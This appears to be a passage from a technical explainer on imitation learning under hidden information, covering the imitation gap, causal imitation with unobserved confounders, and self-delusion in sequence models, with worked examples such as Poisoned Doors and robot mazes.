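If the learner is wrong about what the demonstrator knows, it can infer a reward that leads to the opposite advice. Suppose a driver comes to a fork where one road leads to her destination, for a reward of 4, and the other leads nowhere, for a reward of 0. She can check a map first, but the time and trouble reduce her reward by 1. She already knows the way, so she would learn nothing from the map. Under maximum causal entropy, she checks it with odds of exp(−1) to 1, or 27 per cent of the time.

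An observer who thinks the demonstrator doesn't know the way expects the map to help her a great deal. Without it, each road would be worth 2 on average, and log Z would be log(2e²) = 2.69. With it, log Z would be log(e⁴ + 1) = 4.02, minus the penalty for checking. If she checks 27 per cent of the time, an observer who takes the value of the destination as known will infer a penalty of 2.33. This overestimates her dislike of checking the map by 1.33.

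A newcomer with the true reward should check the map, because checking yields 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than the 2 expected from guessing. With the inferred reward, the newcomer should guess, because checking yields only 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. If the driver were a perfect optimiser and never checked the map, the inferred penalty for checking would grow without limit.

The record does contain a clue, since she nearly always takes the correct road without looking at the map. The observer can notice this only by comparing her choices with how well an uninformed driver could do.

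### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between a teacher's policy and the policy a student learns by imitating it the imitation gap. They prove that when the student sees only part of the state, perfect imitation gives

π(a|o) = E[π_teacher(a|s) | o],

the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that could lie behind the student's observation o. The 77 per cent in the two-door example is an average of this kind.

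A student that imitates the average of a teacher's good decisions can end up with a bad policy. In the Poisoned Doors task, the first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the student can discover by trial and error. Of the remaining doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student sees the teacher open each uncoded door equally often, so it picks one of them at random. With N doors in total, its expected reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or −0.67 for four doors. The student's best policy is to learn the code and open the first door, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

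The gap can also slow the learner down. Weihs and colleagues describe an agent in the middle of a corridor whose goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only nearby squares, so imitation makes it step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is ten squares away and the student can see one square ahead, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 if it walks toward one end and turns back when the goal isn't there.

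In a two-dimensional version of this task, students learned from teachers whose range of vision varied. A student did nearly as well as possible when its teacher had the same range of vision, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further.

ADVISOR trains a second policy purely by imitation and compares it with the teacher. Where the two agree, the student's observations are enough to reproduce the teacher's action, and the student imitates. Where they disagree, the student relies more on reinforcement learning. In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR scored 1, while methods that only imitated, including ones that consulted the teacher during training, scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it almost never found the code.

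The improvement was smaller in realistic tasks. In simulated homes, agents trained with ADVISOR reached a given point 88 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for reinforcement learning and 77 per cent for imitation. When they had to find an object, they learned faster but ended with a success rate of 30 per cent, slightly below the 32 per cent for reinforcement learning alone.

ADVISOR needs to observe the reward during training, and inverse reinforcement learning assumes the reward is unavailable. An observer who can infer the reward from demonstrations could supply it, but only after accounting for what the teacher knew.

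### When copying is enough

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows how to use a causal graph to determine in advance whether copying can match the demonstrator's performance on a single decision. This is useful when the learner has no reward signal. In the paper's example, a program learns to drive from drone footage. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also used.

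In a simplified version, the correct action depends on whether the light matches a variable that the drone does record, and it matches half the time. The driver always acts correctly and earns 1. The footage shows each action half the time in every recorded situation, so a program that reproduces these frequencies earns 0.5 on average. No other policy could do better without seeing the light. In Poisoned Doors, by contrast, a good policy was available but imitation failed to find it.

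They prove that copying can match the demonstrator in every model with a given graph if and only if the learner can observe a set of variables that, once known, leaves no connection between the demonstrator's action and the reward except the effect of the action itself. The driving example fails this test because the tail light influences both the action and the reward. If the light affected only the driver's action, the program could earn the same reward by copying the driver's average behaviour. The two-door example also fails, because the position of the prize affects both the choice and the reward, and a sensor reading only partly reveals it.

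Giving the learner more information can make imitation worse. In a second driving example, the footage also shows whether a car on the left is braking. That car reacts to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. A learner that uses the left-hand car as a clue to the light makes its actions depend on the weather, although the demonstrator's did not. Zhang and colleagues found that the total difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the learner ignored the left-hand car and 0.2937 when it did not.

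The test uses only the graph, so a learner that fails it may still succeed if the probabilities are favourable. In one numerical example, a demonstrator who reacts to hidden information succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and so does a learner that always takes the same action. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to sequences of actions, where a learner's earlier actions can affect what it sees later.

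### Treating one's own actions as evidence

When decisions follow one another, a learner can go wrong by using its own past actions as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew, correctly learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize.

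If the model then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random because it has no information favoring either one. In the pattern it has learned, the chosen box always contains the prize, so it predicts success with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

The error comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. If θ is the hidden fact, a is an action and o is what follows, the two possible calculations are

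P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The calculation should include the factor P(a|θ) when an informed expert chose the action, but not when the learner chose it without knowing θ.

Causal conditioning does not remove this factor, because each term in the product P(A^T||O^T) still conditions on earlier actions, and an informed expert's actions contain information about what the expert knew.

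Suppose the prize in the two-door example stays behind the same door for many rounds. In each round the agent chooses a door and then receives a sensor reading, but doesn't find out whether the choice was correct. The demonstrator sees the prize and chooses correctly 88 per cent of the time. A learner trained on the demonstrator's records first chooses at random, say the left door, and the sensor then indicates the right door. The learner should now believe that the prize is on the left with probability 0.15. If it instead treats its own choice as evidence, as if the demonstrator had made it, the odds that the prize is on the left become 7.39/5.67, a probability of 0.57.

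Further sensor readings may not correct the mistake. Suppose the prize is on the right, but the learner is almost certain that it is on the left. Acting as the demonstrator would, the learner chooses left 88 per cent of the time. If it counts these choices as evidence, they add an average of 1.52 per round to the log odds of the left door, while the sensor subtracts only 1.21. The false belief therefore tends to grow. If the sensor were right 95 per cent of the time, it would subtract 2.65, and the learner would recover. With two doors, a false belief can sustain itself whenever the demonstrator is more accurate than the sensor.

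Ortega and colleagues show the same effect with a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out three times in four and the others once in four, and the expert picks the best one 60 per cent of the time. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it treated its past actions as evidence, but was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three when it treated them as interventions. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the two methods differ.

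The problem also applies to language models, which learn from text by people who knew things they did not state. A word the model generates is not evidence of such knowledge, but the model treats it as evidence when predicting later words. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text already reveals the relevant facts.

Treating actions as interventions corrects the learner's beliefs but does not close the imitation gap. The corrected policy samples a value of θ from the learner's beliefs and acts as the expert would if that value were true, which is called Thompson sampling. In Poisoned Doors, this learner would be correctly uncertain about which door was good but would still open an uncoded door at random, because choosing the coded door requires planning with the reward.

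### When interaction repairs the problem

A learner can avoid self-delusion by training on the consequences of its own actions. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act while an expert who knows θ names the action the expert would have taken. Their method scores the learner on the probability it gave to the expert's action, then continues the interaction from the learner's own action.

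Recorded demonstrations cannot provide this kind of training. If the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the record does not show what the learner's action would have led to. Another record that begins with the learner's action may come from a different value of θ, so collecting more records does not help. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from records alone an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden facts. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, for example, assumes that the hidden variable stays the same throughout each trajectory.

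*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) works out when interaction is enough. It returns to the five slot machines, with noisy feedback after each choice, and compares two learners that know all the relevant probabilities and differ only in whether they count their own choices as evidence. After 2,000 rounds, the learner that did not count them matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. The other learner matched the expert for some settings, but a slight change in the noise could make it repeat its first choice indefinitely, and that choice was right only one time in five. It succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, as the two-door calculation would suggest, because a less accurate expert's actions are weaker evidence.

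Engineers have seen similar behaviour in driving programs that receive their own recent actions as input. These programs may simply repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command, which Swamy and colleagues call latching.

They prove that a learner can eventually match the expert's average reward under two main conditions. What the learner observes must eventually reveal the hidden context, and early mistakes must be recoverable. Their bounds on the long-run shortfall per step depend on how the learner trains:

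- If it acts in the environment and matches the expert's reward features, the shortfall is at most the matching error that remains in the long run. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning belongs to this group.
- If it asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, the shortfall is at most the remaining error multiplied by the cost of recovering from a mistake.
- If it only copies records, the bound adds up its errors from the very beginning, and in some problems the shortfall really is that large.

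The feature-matching result also explains when matching becomes feasible in the two-door example. If the prize stays in place and readings keep arriving, the learner eventually becomes nearly certain of the prize's location and can match any success rate the demonstrator achieves. But the guarantee applies to the average over an endless task, where early losses stop mattering, and not to a single choice of door. Poisoned Doors also violates the second condition, because a wrong door ends the attempt.

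Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known to the expert. In one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it found out the target after 200 steps. Giving the learner its last five observations and actions made it perform worse when it copied records of the expert's behavior. When the learner could ask the expert for corrections, the added history did not cause a sharp decline and eventually improved its predictions of the expert's actions.

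### Learning from fixed records

Experts often can't be questioned, so more recent work looks for assumptions that make recorded demonstrations sufficient. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish between information that only the expert has and noise that neither the expert nor the learner observes. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices using seasonal patterns that the data omit. Changes in operating costs, which the staff don't know about at the time, also affect the final prices. The learner should try to infer the season from past prices, but it should not imitate the effect of the cost changes.

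They assume that the noise is simply added to the expert's action and that noise from k or more steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, then helps to predict the current situation but contains no information about the current noise. Economists call such a variable an instrument. The learner looks for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The learned policy's errors must average to zero given the older history. An ordinary regression of actions on the full recent history would fit part of the noise. The method did better than earlier causal imitation methods in simulated control tasks. But the older history predicts the present less well as k grows, and the learner needs to know k or an upper bound on it.

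Their target policy is still the expert's average action given what the learner has seen, so removing the noise does not close the imitation gap. If an expert who can see an obstacle steers left or right around it, the average action is to drive straight ahead.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies causal graphs to long control tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the learner has a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass helps predict the expert's actions during training, but a learner that relies on it steers into walls when the wind pattern changes.

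They use the causal graph to decide which sensors the learner should ignore, and combine this with two existing methods. IQ-Learn infers a reward through soft Bellman equations like those of maximum causal entropy. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's actions and 0 to the learner's, then trains on both. The table shows the percentage of successful runs after the hidden conditions changed. The last column shows the best result among methods that used all the sensors. In the humanoid mazes, hidden tremors replace the wind.

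| Maze | Expert | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal SQIL | Causal copying | Best with all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9 | 58.9 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid robot, medium | 33.8 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid robot, large | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Ignoring the misleading sensor made the largest difference in the first two mazes. Copying still fell behind in longer tasks because small errors took the robot into situations that the expert never demonstrated. In the last maze even the expert rarely succeeded, and the results are too close to rank the methods.

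The learners need a correct causal graph, and Tagor and colleagues designed these tasks so that one known sensor, the compass, was misleading. The learner also lacks the robot's true orientation, so the conditions for exact imitation do not hold, and the good results are evidence that the approximation works in these mazes. Tests under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem with the compass, because while the wind kept its training pattern, methods that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better.
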